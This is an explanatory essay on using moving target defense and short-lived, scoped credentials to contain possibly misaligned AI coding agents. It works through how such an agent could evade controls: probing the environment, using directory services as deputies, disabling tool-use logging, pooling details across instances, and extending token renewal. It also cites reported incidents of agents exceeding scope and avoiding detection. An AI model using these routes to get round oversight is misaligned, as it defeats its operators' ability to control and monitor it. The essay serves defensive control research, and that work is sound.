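# Randomizing the environment of untrusted AI agents: when moving target defense helps and what it costs

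## Moving target defense and the agent inside the system

Moving target defense is a family of computer security techniques that change properties of a system unpredictably, so that what an attacker has learned about the system stops being true. Security researchers developed it against human attackers and their malicious programs, but organizations that run AI agents face a related problem. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools, files and network services. Its operators may be unsure whether the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims they did not intend. To steal data or switch off a safeguard, a misaligned model would need to know the names and locations of the relevant parts of the system, and the operator controls many of those names and locations.

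### What surrounds an agent

An agent's environment is everything it can observe or act on. For an agent that writes software, this includes the folder that holds the code, the command line, the documentation, the log files and any other machines it can reach over the network. The operator can rearrange this environment between tasks because it is ordinary software, whereas changing the model requires expensive retraining.

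The configuration is the settings, locations and software versions that make up the environment, such as the folder that holds the code, the address a server answers on, and the operating system release. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right of access, and the operator can issue a different one to every agent. A tool's interface is the names, formats and commands an agent uses to operate it. One agent might run tests with the command "test" and another with "verify", while both commands run the same program.

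The operator cannot change some parts of the environment, such as Python's grammar or the addresses of other organizations' public websites. A model also has general knowledge from its training, such as the usual layout of a Linux system. If the operator has kept the defaults, the model knows much of the configuration before its first task.

### From program evolution to moving targets

The idea began with a complaint that computers are too much alike. Software makers distribute identical copies of a program, so an attack that works on one copy tends to work on all of them. According to course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the Slammer worm infected 75,000 database servers with the same code on every machine.

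Cohen (1993), in *Operating system protection through program evolution*, proposed automatically rewriting programs into different but equivalent versions. *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, a set of University of Auckland lecture slides on the paper, defines two programs as equivalent if identical inputs produce identical outputs. One version may still run slower or take up more space than another. The methods included swapping instructions for others with the same effect, reordering them, and inserting garbage code. Cohen aimed to complicate attacks until "the cost of attack is too high to be worth performing", as quoted by Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015) in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*. He did not expect this to make break-ins impossible.

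Four years later, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) supplied a general rule and a working demonstration in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. The rule was that details a programming language leaves open should be random instead of "unspecified but usually constant". For instance, a language fixes what a program must do but not exactly where in memory the program keeps its data, yet in practice every copy keeps its data in the same place.

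For the demonstration, they modified a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Whenever a function needed more than 16 bytes of temporary storage, the compiler added a random multiple of 8 bytes of padding, from 8 to 64. This broke a known attack on a Linux printing program, because the attack depended on an exact distance between two items in memory. Processor time in two test programs barely changed. The protection was only partial, because the attack also relied on a second predictable location, which the padding did not move.

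Address space layout randomization brought the approach into everyday use. It places the main regions of a program's memory at random positions, so an attacker who needs the address of a particular function has to guess. The PaX project, which wrote security patches for Linux, published the first design in 2001, and by 2011 OpenBSD, Linux, Windows and Apple's iOS all had some form of it. PaX described the goal as making a class of attacks fail "with a quantifiable probability". In its design document, PaX also noted that a wrong guess will most likely crash the program and so reveal the attacker. The chance of a correct guess depends on the number of possible positions, and Homescu and colleagues cite a brute-force search that defeated a 32-bit version in 216 seconds.

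These ideas became a US government research program around 2010. NITRD, which coordinates federal research on information technology, held a summit in August 2009 after collecting 238 responses to a call for ideas. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs’ Report* (2009) says that addresses, names and software stay the same for long periods, which lets attackers map a system, plan at leisure and reuse the result elsewhere. The report says a moving target defense needs a "space to move" and a "mechanism to move". The space is a set of working alternatives, different enough that a flaw in one is unlikely to affect the rest. The mechanism switches among them, either on a schedule or in response to events such as a suspected attack. Slides by NITRD (2011) show that Moving Target was one of three initial themes for federal cybersecurity research in 2010, and NIST, the US standards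 institute, still listed it when presenting the federal research plan of December 2011.

Adoption of moving target defense has been slow outside memory layouts. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons: the changes have to outpace the attacker, often within seconds; few people have the expertise; a scheme designed for one system rarely suits another; and nobody has a tractable method for deciding what to vary, how often, and with what trade-offs. The paper suggests that AI agents could generate the variants and schedule the changes. This is awkward for an operator who distrusts its own agents, because the model that runs the randomization also has access to the secrets behind it.

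### Variants, keys and entropy

Forrest and colleagues' compiler could give each copy of a program its own layout, which then stayed fixed. In *Moving Target Techniques*, Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) call this spatial diversity (variety among machines) and contrast it with temporal diversity (variety in one machine over time). Spatial diversity keeps a single attack from spreading to every machine, but it does much less against someone with months to study one machine, because what they learn about its layout stays true.

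A defense that keeps changing tries to close that gap. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) describe the hope that the system will have changed by the time the attacker has learned its properties and built an attack. For a server that runs continuously, they note, this means altering the program as it runs or, more disruptively, restarting it with a new randomization. The re-randomization interval is the time between random changes. Movement can also help the attacker. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of an application that migrates between Linux, Windows and Mac, where an attacker who can break only the Windows version just has to wait for the application to move to Windows.

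Most of these schemes depend on keeping the randomization key secret. This key is the random value that determines which variant is running. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, describes a method in which the defender scrambles a program's instructions with a randomly chosen key, and the computer unscrambles them with the same key just before running them. Instructions that an intruder inserts were never scrambled, so this step turns them into nonsense. An intruder who has the key can scramble them correctly, so the defense no longer works.

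Entropy measures, in bits, the attacker's uncertainty about which variant is in use. With N equally likely variants, it is log2 N. Suppose an operator picks a server's address uniformly at random from 1,024 internal addresses. An attacker who knows the scheme but not the chosen address faces log2 1,024 = 10 bits of entropy, and a single guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. If the attacker learns from a log file that the address is in the lower half of the range, 512 candidates remain and the entropy falls to 9 bits. If the log file contains the address itself, the entropy falls to zero and the randomization no longer protects the server. The padding in the 1997 compiler had eight possible values, so it gave 3 bits of entropy for each padded request.

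The equal odds matter. In general, entropy is the sum of −p log2 p over all the variants, where p is the probability of each. If a script picks the first of 1,024 addresses half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,023, the entropy is about 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely addresses. But an attacker who tries the first address succeeds half the time.

### The agent is already inside

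Moving target defense works because the defender's own programs can use the randomized layout, while the classic attacker starts outside and lacks the key. Forrest and colleagues described automatically generated secrets that are "transparent to properly functioning code", but that misbehaving code must possess to succeed. According to PaX, an attack that needs to know addresses in advance works with 100% reliability if the attacker can read them from the program's memory, but with only a small probability if the attacker has to guess.

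An agent starts on the wrong side of this divide because it may be both the properly functioning code and the attacker. To fix a bug, it has to know where the code is, hold a credential to access it and use the right commands. The agent can't do the work unless the operator supplies these, but supplying them removes its uncertainty about those parts of the environment. Their entropy is then zero, however many variants exist.

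Forrest and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem when they considered giving system files different names on every machine. Intruding code would struggle to find the files, but so would administrators, who would need a secure interface to translate the random names back into standard ones. An operator can give that interface to human administrators and keep it from intruders, but with an agent the operator has to decide name by name what to translate. Okhravi and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks, where changing a machine's numerical address may achieve nothing if the attacker can query the directory service that converts fixed, readable names into current addresses. A company that changes its servers' addresses every night would gain very little if any agent could look up "customer database" and get the new address.

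One branch of the field does without secrets. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run several variants of a program on the same input and watch for differences in behavior, so an attacker has to compromise all the variants at once. Knowing how the variants differ then helps the attacker much less. But the design protects a program from malicious input, and an agent that misuses a valid credential sends an ordinary request, which every variant would probably treat the same way.

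The experiments and designs from Cohen to Okhravi and colleagues concern attacks on software, and none involved an AI agent. Applying their conclusions to agents is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on which part of the agent's knowledge the defense targets.

### Two hundred coding agents

Suppose a company runs 200 instances of one model, each a separate running copy with its own task and working memory. Each instance gets a coding task that lasts about an hour and needs a code repository (a store of source files with a record of changes), a package service that supplies the ready-made software the code relies on, and tools for editing, searching and testing. Running around the clock, the instances handle about 4,800 tasks a day. The company builds every environment from one template, so all 200 are identical.

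| Part of the environment | What the instance has to know | What the company can change | What the instance can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Where its own repository is, and a credential for it | Folder, server name, credential | Other teams' repositories, the credential for releasing software |
| Package service | An address that answers, and the names of packages | Address, credential, which server replies | The service's administrative controls, its list of other users |
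| Tools | The current commands and their formats | Names, formats, which tools are present | Tools for releasing software, the way the company records tool use |

Randomization can affect what an instance brings from earlier tasks, what it learns from other instances, and the parts of the environment its task does not need. It cannot hide what the instance has to know for its current task.

Knowledge can outlast a task even though each instance starts with its own working memory. An instance may leave notes in a file, the company may give its agents long-term memory, or a developer may train the next version of the model on records of past work. In an environment that never changes, a note of the release server's address could stay accurate for months. If the company moves the server every hour, a later instance that finds the note gets only an old address.

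Information passed between instances similarly loses value, provided that their environments differ. Suppose each instance reaches the package service at its own address, drawn independently from 1,024 possibilities. An instance that knows its own address still has 10 bits of uncertainty about another instance's, and if it shares its address, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the address is right for the recipient. If all 200 instances shared a single random address, an outsider would still face 10 bits of uncertainty, but any instance could tell the others where to look.

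Both effects are more limited against a capable agent than they were against the attack scripts of 1997. Forrest and colleagues could count on a script written for one memory layout failing on another, but a capable agent can read an error message, look around and try something else. It can also pass on a method instead of an address, such as looking in the configuration file that lists every server, and the method still works after each change as long as the file stays accurate. Randomization then makes the agent do some extra reconnaissance, the part of an attack spent learning how the target is arranged, which helps the company mainly if that searching is slow or visible.

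The old analogy fits best when the agent doesn't need the randomized information for its task. An instance repairing a billing program has no use for the release server's address and knows nearly as little about that server as an outsider does. The company can keep the full 10 bits of randomization and treat an attempt on a wrong address as a warning, much as a crash signals a failed guess under address space layout randomization. This works only if the instance cannot look up the address or try all 1,024 possibilities unnoticed. The company must also know in advance what a task requires, which it often will not for open-ended coding work. When it does know, it can more simply block access to the release server and randomize the address as a second barrier in case the block fails.

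## Which attacks depend on a predictable environment

Moving a company's release server every hour could hinder an AI agent that is trying to publish an unauthorized software release, because the agent first has to find the server. It would not hinder an agent that hides a flaw in the code it is editing, because the company has already given it that code. To decide what is worth randomizing, the company has to work out what each attack depends on.

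### Listing what an attack needs

Hamlet and Lamb (2016) suspected that organizations had adopted so few moving target defenses because the changes broke things that users and administrators relied on. Their paper, *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, uses separate diagrams for users, administrators and attackers. Each arrow in a diagram is a step that must succeed before the next can begin, with an estimate of the effort it takes. The defender looks for steps that only attackers take and makes those harder.

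Two researchers used the example of combining address space layout randomization with data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running instructions stored in areas meant for data. They estimated that the combination raised the attacker's costs by more than 150% and the user's by less than 1%. They assigned the scores themselves and consider the ranking of steps more important than the exact values.

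An agent may be both a user and an attacker, so the company has to compare what the agent's tasks require with what harmful actions require, rather than compare users with attackers. Publishing an unauthorized release, for example, requires the release server's address, a credential for that server and the command that starts a release. Repairing the billing program requires none of these, so they are candidates for randomization.

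Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) divide an attack into five phases: reconnaissance, access (probing a chosen target in detail), development of the attack, launch, and persistence (keeping a foothold afterwards). They judge that changing network addresses mainly hinders reconnaissance, while moving an application between operating systems does more against access, development and persistence.

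For each item that only the harm requires, the company can ask:

1. Could some other task assigned to this instance supply it?
2. Will a tool or service tell the agent the current value?
3. Can the agent find it by searching or guessing without anyone noticing?
4. If the agent does learn the value, will it change before the agent can use it?

Randomization cannot protect a value that the task gives the agent or that a tool will look up for it. If the agent has to search for the value, the outcome depends on how long the search takes and how soon the value changes. An attack fails if the agent lacks anything the attack requires, but several routes may lead to the same harm, and the company has to check them all.

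### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

In *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014) set out three conditions for an effective moving target defense. They divide the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could use, into a static part S and a changing part D.

Coverage means that the defense moves everything the attack could use. Formally, I(D;S) = 0 and ¬expl(S), where D is the part that changes and S is the part that stays static. I(D;S) is the mutual information between D and S, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If it is zero, the static part reveals nothing about the changing part. ¬expl(S) means that the static part is not enough for an attack by itself.

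Coverage fails, for example, if a configuration file in a fixed place lists the release server's current address. It also fails if a second server with a fixed address accepts releases, because the agent can use that server instead.

Hobson and colleagues considered and rejected measuring coverage as the share of the attack surface that moves. A system in which half the surface moves would score 50% even if the other half exposed everything an attacker needed, which would make it no safer than a system in which nothing moved. It also matters which part moves. If only 10% of a company's data is valuable, defenses that protect 50% and 80% of the data may both miss the valuable part. Attackers also focus on whatever doesn't move. When some widely used Windows libraries kept fixed positions in memory, many attacks targeted them.

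Hobson and colleagues therefore treat coverage as all or nothing for each kind of attack. The company could have full coverage against unauthorized releases and none against hidden flaws, so someone told that its environment is "mostly randomized" would learn very little about its safety.

Unpredictability requires the changing part of the environment to have high entropy (H(D) >> 0). How high depends on the attacker, and the effective entropy can be lower than it looks if several things move together. The Linux systems that Hobson and colleagues examined gave shared libraries 28 bits of entropy, but the libraries kept fixed distances from one another, so an attacker who found one could locate the rest. The company would repeat this mistake if it drew one random number each night and added it to every server's usual address. Each instance has to know the package service's new address, so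 if it also knew the usual addresses, it could calculate the random number and find the release server.

Timeliness concerns when the change happens. It requires that I(D(t0+T); D(τ)) = 0 for every time τ up to t0, where t0 is the time of the attacker's latest observation and T is how long the attack takes. This means that nothing the attacker has seen of the system's past states helps predict its state when the attack lands. Rotating through a fixed list of addresses fails this test, because anyone who knows the list can predict tomorrow's address from today's. Drawing a new address at random every hour makes an address recorded last week useless. But an agent that finds the current address in a log can connect seconds later, usually long before the next change.

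Hobson and colleagues call poor timing the greatest flaw they saw in existing techniques. Frequent changes alone are not enough, because a change has to come between the attacker's observation and next action, and a defender often cannot detect an attacker who is only observing. They derived their conditions from an analysis of defenses for memory and program code and did not test them on AI agents. They say it is often easy to tell whether a system meets a condition, but much harder to calculate how far it falls short.

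### Five kinds of attack

Evans and colleagues took the attacker's perspective and asked what repeated randomization adds to randomizing once at the start. In their model, the defender draws a random key and uses it to alter the service. Legitimate requests still work, but a certain class of attacks becomes harmless. An attacker who learns or guesses the key can adapt the attack to it, but the attack fails if the key changes before the attack is complete.

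Randomization has to keep legitimate requests working, so it can't block an agent that does harm through those requests. Saving a file to the repository is legitimate and has to work under every key, whether the file contains a repair or a hidden flaw.

Evans and colleagues designed the model for low-level changes that software can make automatically, such as changing where a program keeps its data in memory. Renaming tools and moving servers are higher-level changes. Evans and colleagues note that such changes typically take manual effort and make security much harder to reason about. Their classes of attack probably apply to agents better than their numbers do.

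A circumvention attack doesn't depend on anything the defense changes. For example, randomizing a web server's memory does not stop an attack that exploits a mistake in the application's own logic. Evans and colleagues find no advantage in repeated change against such attacks, because they work the same way under every randomization key. For an agent, circumvention means misusing access it was given for its task, such as by putting a flaw in its own repository or sending the code to an outside website. Okhravi and colleagues similarly note that changing network addresses does not interfere with a connection that a machine inside the network opens to a malicious server outside.

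An agent can also get around the defense by using things the operator doesn't control and so can't randomize. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with the help of credentials that third parties had left publicly exposed.

In a deputy attack, the attacker gets a trusted program to carry out the attack. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the term, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. A random file name might have stopped this user, but only if no program would reveal it.

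When a defense randomizes names or addresses, an attacker's obvious deputy is the directory service that translates them. Evans and colleagues find that changing them repeatedly gives no advantage here either. In *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*, Green, MacFarland and colleagues examined a defense that gives each new client a fresh address, typically valid for five seconds or less. The defense cannot distinguish legitimate clients from automated attackers that request an address and use it immediately.

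Green and colleagues also say that such a defense should authorize each client individually and be able to withdraw one client's access without disturbing the others. These safeguards would still be useful with agents. For example, the directory service could check which task an instance is working on and refuse to translate "release server" if the task is a billing repair. This refusal is ordinary access control, and the random address adds a second barrier.

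Repeatedly changing the environment at most doubles the expected time of a brute-force attack, which tries every possibility, because it only stops the attacker from ruling out earlier guesses. Attackers can also reduce the entropy they face with an attack that works for many keys at once. Evans and colleagues describe an old trick of placing a long run of do-nothing instructions before the malicious code, so that a jump to any point in the run reaches that code. A run of 127 such instructions can cancel up to 7 bits of entropy. Similarly, an agent could search the contents of every file for the word "release" instead of guessing a folder's name. This search works whatever the folder is called, so randomizing the name adds nothing unless the company also limits which files the agent can search.

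Probing attacks first learn something about how the environment is currently configured and then use it. Evans and colleagues think that very frequent changes could stop some of these attacks, but software can automatically build an attack from a probe's result, so the change would have to happen within about two network round trips. An agent probes in much the same way when it lists a directory, reads an error message and tries another command. It may be slower than a prepared script, but an hourly change would still usually come too late.

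There is some evidence that AI agents learn to probe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run at OpenAI in which agents increasingly probed and exploited parts of their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. In some cases they received rewards after doing so, which can reinforce the behavior. This suggests a risk for moving target defense, although the run did not test it. If a company renames a tool without telling the instance that needs it, the instance may conclude that the tool is broken and look for another way, in which case randomization would provoke the reconnaissance it was meant to prevent.

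Incremental attacks need many successful probes, each of which reveals a piece of the secret. Evans and colleagues consider these the most promising case for repeated change. A four-byte key has more than four billion possible values, but an attacker who can test one byte at a time needs at most 1,024 probes. If the key changes partway through, the attacker has to start again. Over those 1,024 probes, changing the key every 4 probes instead of every 100 cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than 100,000.

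An agent might collect the address of the customer database in one task, the name of an account that can read it in another and the export command in a third. If all three change every night, the pieces are useful only if the agent collects them on the same day. The defense is also stronger if the agent cannot check each piece separately. Evans and colleagues point out that combining defenses multiplies the attacker's work only if the attacker has to break them all at once. Different error messages for a wrong address and a wrong account would let the agent solve one problem at a time, so it would be better to return the same error for both.

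### Does an agent on the inside make the defense pointless?

Agents are well suited to circumvention and deputy attacks, which could suggest that moving target defense is useless against an attacker who is already inside. Research on flooding attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic, provides the closest test of this argument.

In *A Moving Target Defense Approach to Mitigate DDoS Attacks against Proxy-Based Architectures*, Venkatesan, Albanese and colleagues studied services that hide behind relay machines called proxies. Clients log in and learn the address of one proxy, but some are insiders who pass the addresses to an outside attacker. In one earlier design, each login led to a randomly chosen proxy, which helped insiders because they could collect addresses by logging in repeatedly. With 50 active proxies, an insider would need about 225 logins on average to find them all. If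 the service always sends a given client to the same proxy, an insider learns only one address until the service moves its clients to other proxies.

The company could make the same mistake with its package service. If it ran 50 package servers and assigned one at random to each task, instances that pooled their knowledge would find all 50 after about 225 tasks, which 200 instances would finish in little more than an hour. Giving each team a fixed server would limit what that team's instances could learn.

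Venkatesan and colleagues also calculated the effect of replacing proxies regularly. With 40 active proxies and 100 logins by insiders, the insiders ended up knowing 37 of the active proxies on average if the service replaced none. They knew 26 if it replaced half as many proxies in each round as there were insiders, and 20 if it replaced as many as there were insiders.

Fixed assignments can also help identify the insider. When a proxy is attacked, the service replaces it with two new ones and divides its clients between them. If the attacks continue, the service splits the affected group again. With one insider among 64 clients, six splits are enough to isolate the insider. These results come from mathematical models and simulations in which insiders do little more than log in and leak addresses. A capable agent could also search for addresses elsewhere or hold back to avoid being isolated.

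Human insiders present a similar problem because they often know their organization's access rules. In *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control*, Balogun and Takabi propose changing the rules so that an insider who has learned the old ones cannot rely on them. Their system looks for attributes that tend to occur together, such as an employee's department and location, and uses them to write new rules. They report that it produces adequate rules without making access control less usable. The paper describes ongoing work and concerns people, not AI agents.

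The argument about inside agents is right about anything that the task supplies or a tool will look up. But it relies on the false assumption that an agent inside the company's systems knows everything about them, when each instance knows only one part of them at one time. If each team has different addresses, a leaked address also shows which team's instances to investigate.

### Five harms

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a register from the AI evaluation organization METR, scores incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and acted to avoid detection. The table applies the sorting procedure to five hypothetical harms at the example company, on the assumption that the company draws new addresses, account names and commands at random every night and tells each instance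 only what its task requires.

| Possible harm | What the instance needs to know | Kind of attack | Does it need knowledge that randomization would invalidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a flaw in the code it is editing | Where its own repository is, and a credential for it | Circumvention | No. The task supplies both. |
| Copying another team's code, using the directory service to find it | The team's name, and a credential that also works there | Deputy | No. The service supplies the current address. |
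| Switching off the recording of tool use after searching for the setting | Where the setting is now | Probing | Only if the setting moves in the seconds or minutes between finding it and changing it. |
| Publishing an unauthorized release, using a note from last week | The release server's address, a credential and the release command | Probing, with a long delay | Yes. The address and command in the note are out of date. |
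| Copying the customer database, using details collected over several days | The database's address, an account name and the export command | Incremental | Yes. The early details expire before the instances have the rest. |

Each answer depends on what else the agents can reach. If the company gives them a search tool that covers current server logs, an instance with last week's note can look up the release server's new address and command. The "yes" for the unauthorized release then becomes a "no", even though the company still moves the server every night. The company would have to recheck the table whenever it added a search tool, a directory or a shared log.

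## Issuing credentials that expire or work only once

If a search tool reveals the release server's address and the release command, only the credential still prevents an unauthorized release. Credentials are also easier to change than most of the environment. Moving a server can break every program that uses it, but a service can stop accepting one instance's credential without affecting the other 199 instances.

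### From identity to token

Many companies give their software an API key, a long random string that a program sends with each request. The key works for anyone who has it, usually until someone cancels it. The company could instead issue each instance a token, a digitally signed credential with built-in limits, at the start of every task. For the billing repair, the process would run as follows:

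1. The platform starts the instance. An identity service checks the platform's records to confirm which instance it is and where it is running, then gives it a short-lived identity document.
2. The instance presents this document to an issuing service, which looks up the assigned task and returns a token. The token lists the one service that should accept it, the actions it permits (its scope) and the time it expires. Here it might allow reading and writing the billing repository for one hour.
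3. The instance sends the token with each request. The repository checks the signature and the limits before it responds.
4. The token expires. If the task is still running, the instance can ask the issuing service for another.
5. If the task ends early or the instance does something suspicious, the company revokes the token before it expires.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a proposed architecture for controlling agents, uses much the same sequence. It identifies each instance through SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, and exchanges that identity for a short-lived token covering one class of action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a separate account for every agent and a token that identifies both the agent and the person it is working for. The receiving service can then apply that person's permissions, so an attacker gains less by using the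 agent as a confused deputy.

Revocation is the least dependable step. A service can check a signed token quickly because it doesn't have to contact the issuer, but it may therefore keep accepting a token that the issuer has cancelled. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research networks, warns that signed tokens may be impossible to revoke without extra measures. In that case a leaked token works until it expires, so the company has to choose the lifetime as if revocation will fail.

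*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that SPIFFE's identity check depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where the software runs, which is difficult when agents work across several organizations. Even within one organization, the identity document shows which instance is requesting a credential, but not what the model will do with it.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, discusses granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterward. The Forum calls this promising but lists it as an open research question because it is inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. The method suits the example company better because its tasks are separate and last about an hour.

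### What a copied credential is worth

An agent might copy a credential to use in a later task or share with another instance. How useful the copy is depends on the kind of credential.

| Credential | What a copy allows | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Everything the original allows, until someone cancels it | Nothing extra is out of reach |
| Short-lived token | Everything the original allows, until it expires | Save it for next week, or use one it finds in an old log |
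| Single-use token | One action, if nobody has used the original yet | Use it twice, or let two instances use it |
| Token tied to one machine | Nothing, unless the agent also has that machine's private key | Use the token alone from another machine |

Anyone who has a long-lived key can use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who has the key.

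A single-use token would suit the release server. The company could issue one after a human approves a release, and the server would refuse it the second time. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) use this approach for login codes sent to a person's phone, which expire after 10 minutes and work only once. If an instance copies its release token, only one of the two will work, and a second attempt warns the company that two parties have the token. But the copy works if it arrives first. Single use also makes honest errors harder to recover from, because if the connection drops after the server has accepted the token, the instance needs a new one to try again.

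The issuer can tie a token to a machine by linking it to a private key that stays on that machine. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a version in which each request needs a fresh signature covering the action, the address, the time and a number used only once. Someone who copies only the token cannot make that signature. This protection fails if the agent can read the private key, so a separate process or a secure chip should hold it. Even then, the agent may be able to pass requests from other instances through its own machine, which will sign them.

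*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes keeping credentials in a separate process, called a credential wallet. The agent asks the wallet to act and never receives the credential. The wallet gives the same message for every refusal, so refusals do not reveal its rules.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system, made by their own company, Corvic, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. An agent chooses a connection, such as "GitHub", and a trusted component adds the key to the request after it leaves the agent's sandbox. The researchers ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox. They searched its settings and files for the key, and sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the key went to the wrong place. All 16 checks gave the intended result,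 including one confirming that a legitimate GitHub request still worked. This is evidence about the sandbox where agents' code runs, but a fixed list of checks is a much weaker test than a misaligned model looking for the key.

### How much time expiry leaves an attacker

Suppose an instance finds another instance's token at a random moment in its lifetime L. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. An attack that takes time a succeeds if at least that much time is left, so its chance of finishing is

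P = 1 − a/L, if a is less than L, and zero otherwise.

A ten-minute attack has a 1 − 10/60 = 83% chance of finishing before a one-hour token expires, and a 1 − 10/15 = 33% chance with a fifteen-minute token. With a ten-minute token, the chance is zero. With a 24-hour token it is 99%, so replacing credentials every night does almost nothing to stop an attack this fast, though it does stop an instance from using a credential it saved last week.

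The formula assumes that the moment is random, but an instance misusing its own token receives it when it is new. The instance has the full fifteen minutes, so the ten-minute attack always has time to finish. An instance that watches a shared log can similarly wait for a new token to appear.

Renewal weakens the limit further. If the issuing service renews fifteen-minute tokens for as long as a task runs, an instance with an hour-long task has an hour of continuous access and can start a ten-minute attack at any time in the first 50 minutes. Cutting the token lifetime to five minutes would only make the instance renew more often. The length of access depends mainly on when the service stops renewing, and if the agent can keep its task open by reporting that the work is unfinished, there may be no limit.

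Short lifetimes still cut off an instance that has copied a token but cannot renew it. But some systems also issue a longer-lived secret called a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. NHIMG, an industry group for software and machine identity, points out that a thief with the refresh token can keep access far beyond the stated lifetime. The company would do better to require a new identity check at each renewal, and to refuse renewal after a fixed time unless someone outside the agent's control extends the task.

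### What forced password changes achieved

For decades, organizations have made people change their passwords on a schedule, for much the same reason a company would replace its agents' credentials. The evidence on whether scheduled changes work comes from human passwords, not agents.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required a new password every three months. For 7,752 accounts, they started from at least one usable old password they had cracked and tried to find a later one by making small edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". When they could test guesses offline, on their own computer, they found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. With a smaller set of edits, they could break 17% of the accounts in fewer than five guesses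 on average, few enough to try on a live login page. Among people who had made such edits before, the offline success rate rose to 63%. The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack at all, which probably raises these figures somewhat.

Zhang and colleagues accept that password expiry hinders an attacker who wants lasting access, although not one who does all the damage immediately. But they object that people make the new password too much like the old one.

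Even if each new password were unrelated to the last, changing passwords would do little to stop guessing. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, calculated that the benefit is minor at best. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the owner picks a new random password every three months, the attacker tries a quarter of the possibilities against each one and succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴ = 68%. Changing it every day lowers this only to 63%.

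NIST now tells services not to require periodic password changes, but to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

Some of the experience with people's passwords doesn't apply to secrets that a machine generates. If keys are random and independent, an old one gives no clue to the next. A 128-bit random key is also too long to guess, whether or not it changes, and programs don't need to memorize it. But if the company's script numbers its keys "release-0412", "release-0413" and so on, an old key can reveal the next one, just as a person's old password can.

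Other lessons still apply. Expiry does little against an agent that acts immediately, and the company should replace a credential as soon as it suspects a leak. Frequent replacement is still a burden, though now on the programs that depend on the credential rather than on people's memories.

### Randomness, expiry and scope

Only some of the benefit of switching from API keys to short-lived tokens comes from randomness. If the release server accepted a random key that never expired, an agent without the key could not guess it, but an agent that copied it could publish releases for years. If the key instead expired every hour but consisted of the server's name and the current time, an agent that had seen one key could work out all the others.

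If a permanent random key could only read the billing repository, an agent could copy the key and use it forever, but could not use it to publish a release.

Ordinary API keys are already random enough, so short-lived tokens improve on them mostly through expiry and narrow scope. Randomness is still needed to make each replacement token unpredictable. In moving target defense terms, the token's lifetime is the re-randomization interval. Of these properties, only scope, which is ordinary access control, limits what an agent can do with its own valid token.

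*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria et al., 2026) found 119 working GitHub credentials exposed on public websites. Together they gave read and write access to 9,720 code repositories, and one credential alone reached 3,496. Limiting that credential to a single repository would have greatly reduced the potential damage, even if it never expired.

Hiding a credential from the agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. If the key permits deleting a repository, the agent can still ask the trusted component to delete one. Kenney and colleagues scored threats to a system like theirs by likelihood and severity, up to a maximum of 25. They judged that keeping keys in the trusted component lowered the score for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the score for overly broad permissions only from 20 to 15.

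A token can allow an agent to send email, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an ordinary scope does not specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. Likewise, permission to save code also lets an agent save code with a hidden flaw.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

Without automatic expiry, companies often leave leaked credentials valid for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the secrets found in public code that were valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. It puts the figure at 77% for secrets leaked in 2025, so most companies seem to replace a leaked secret fairly early or not at all. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

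Demir and colleagues scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. This average probably overstates how long credentials typically stay public, because the scan missed any that their owners had already canceled.

The researchers then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of exposed credentials fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Many owners had evidently deleted the credential from the page without canceling it, which does not help if someone has already copied it. After about six months, 660 of the 1,175 credentials that had worked at the start were still valid.

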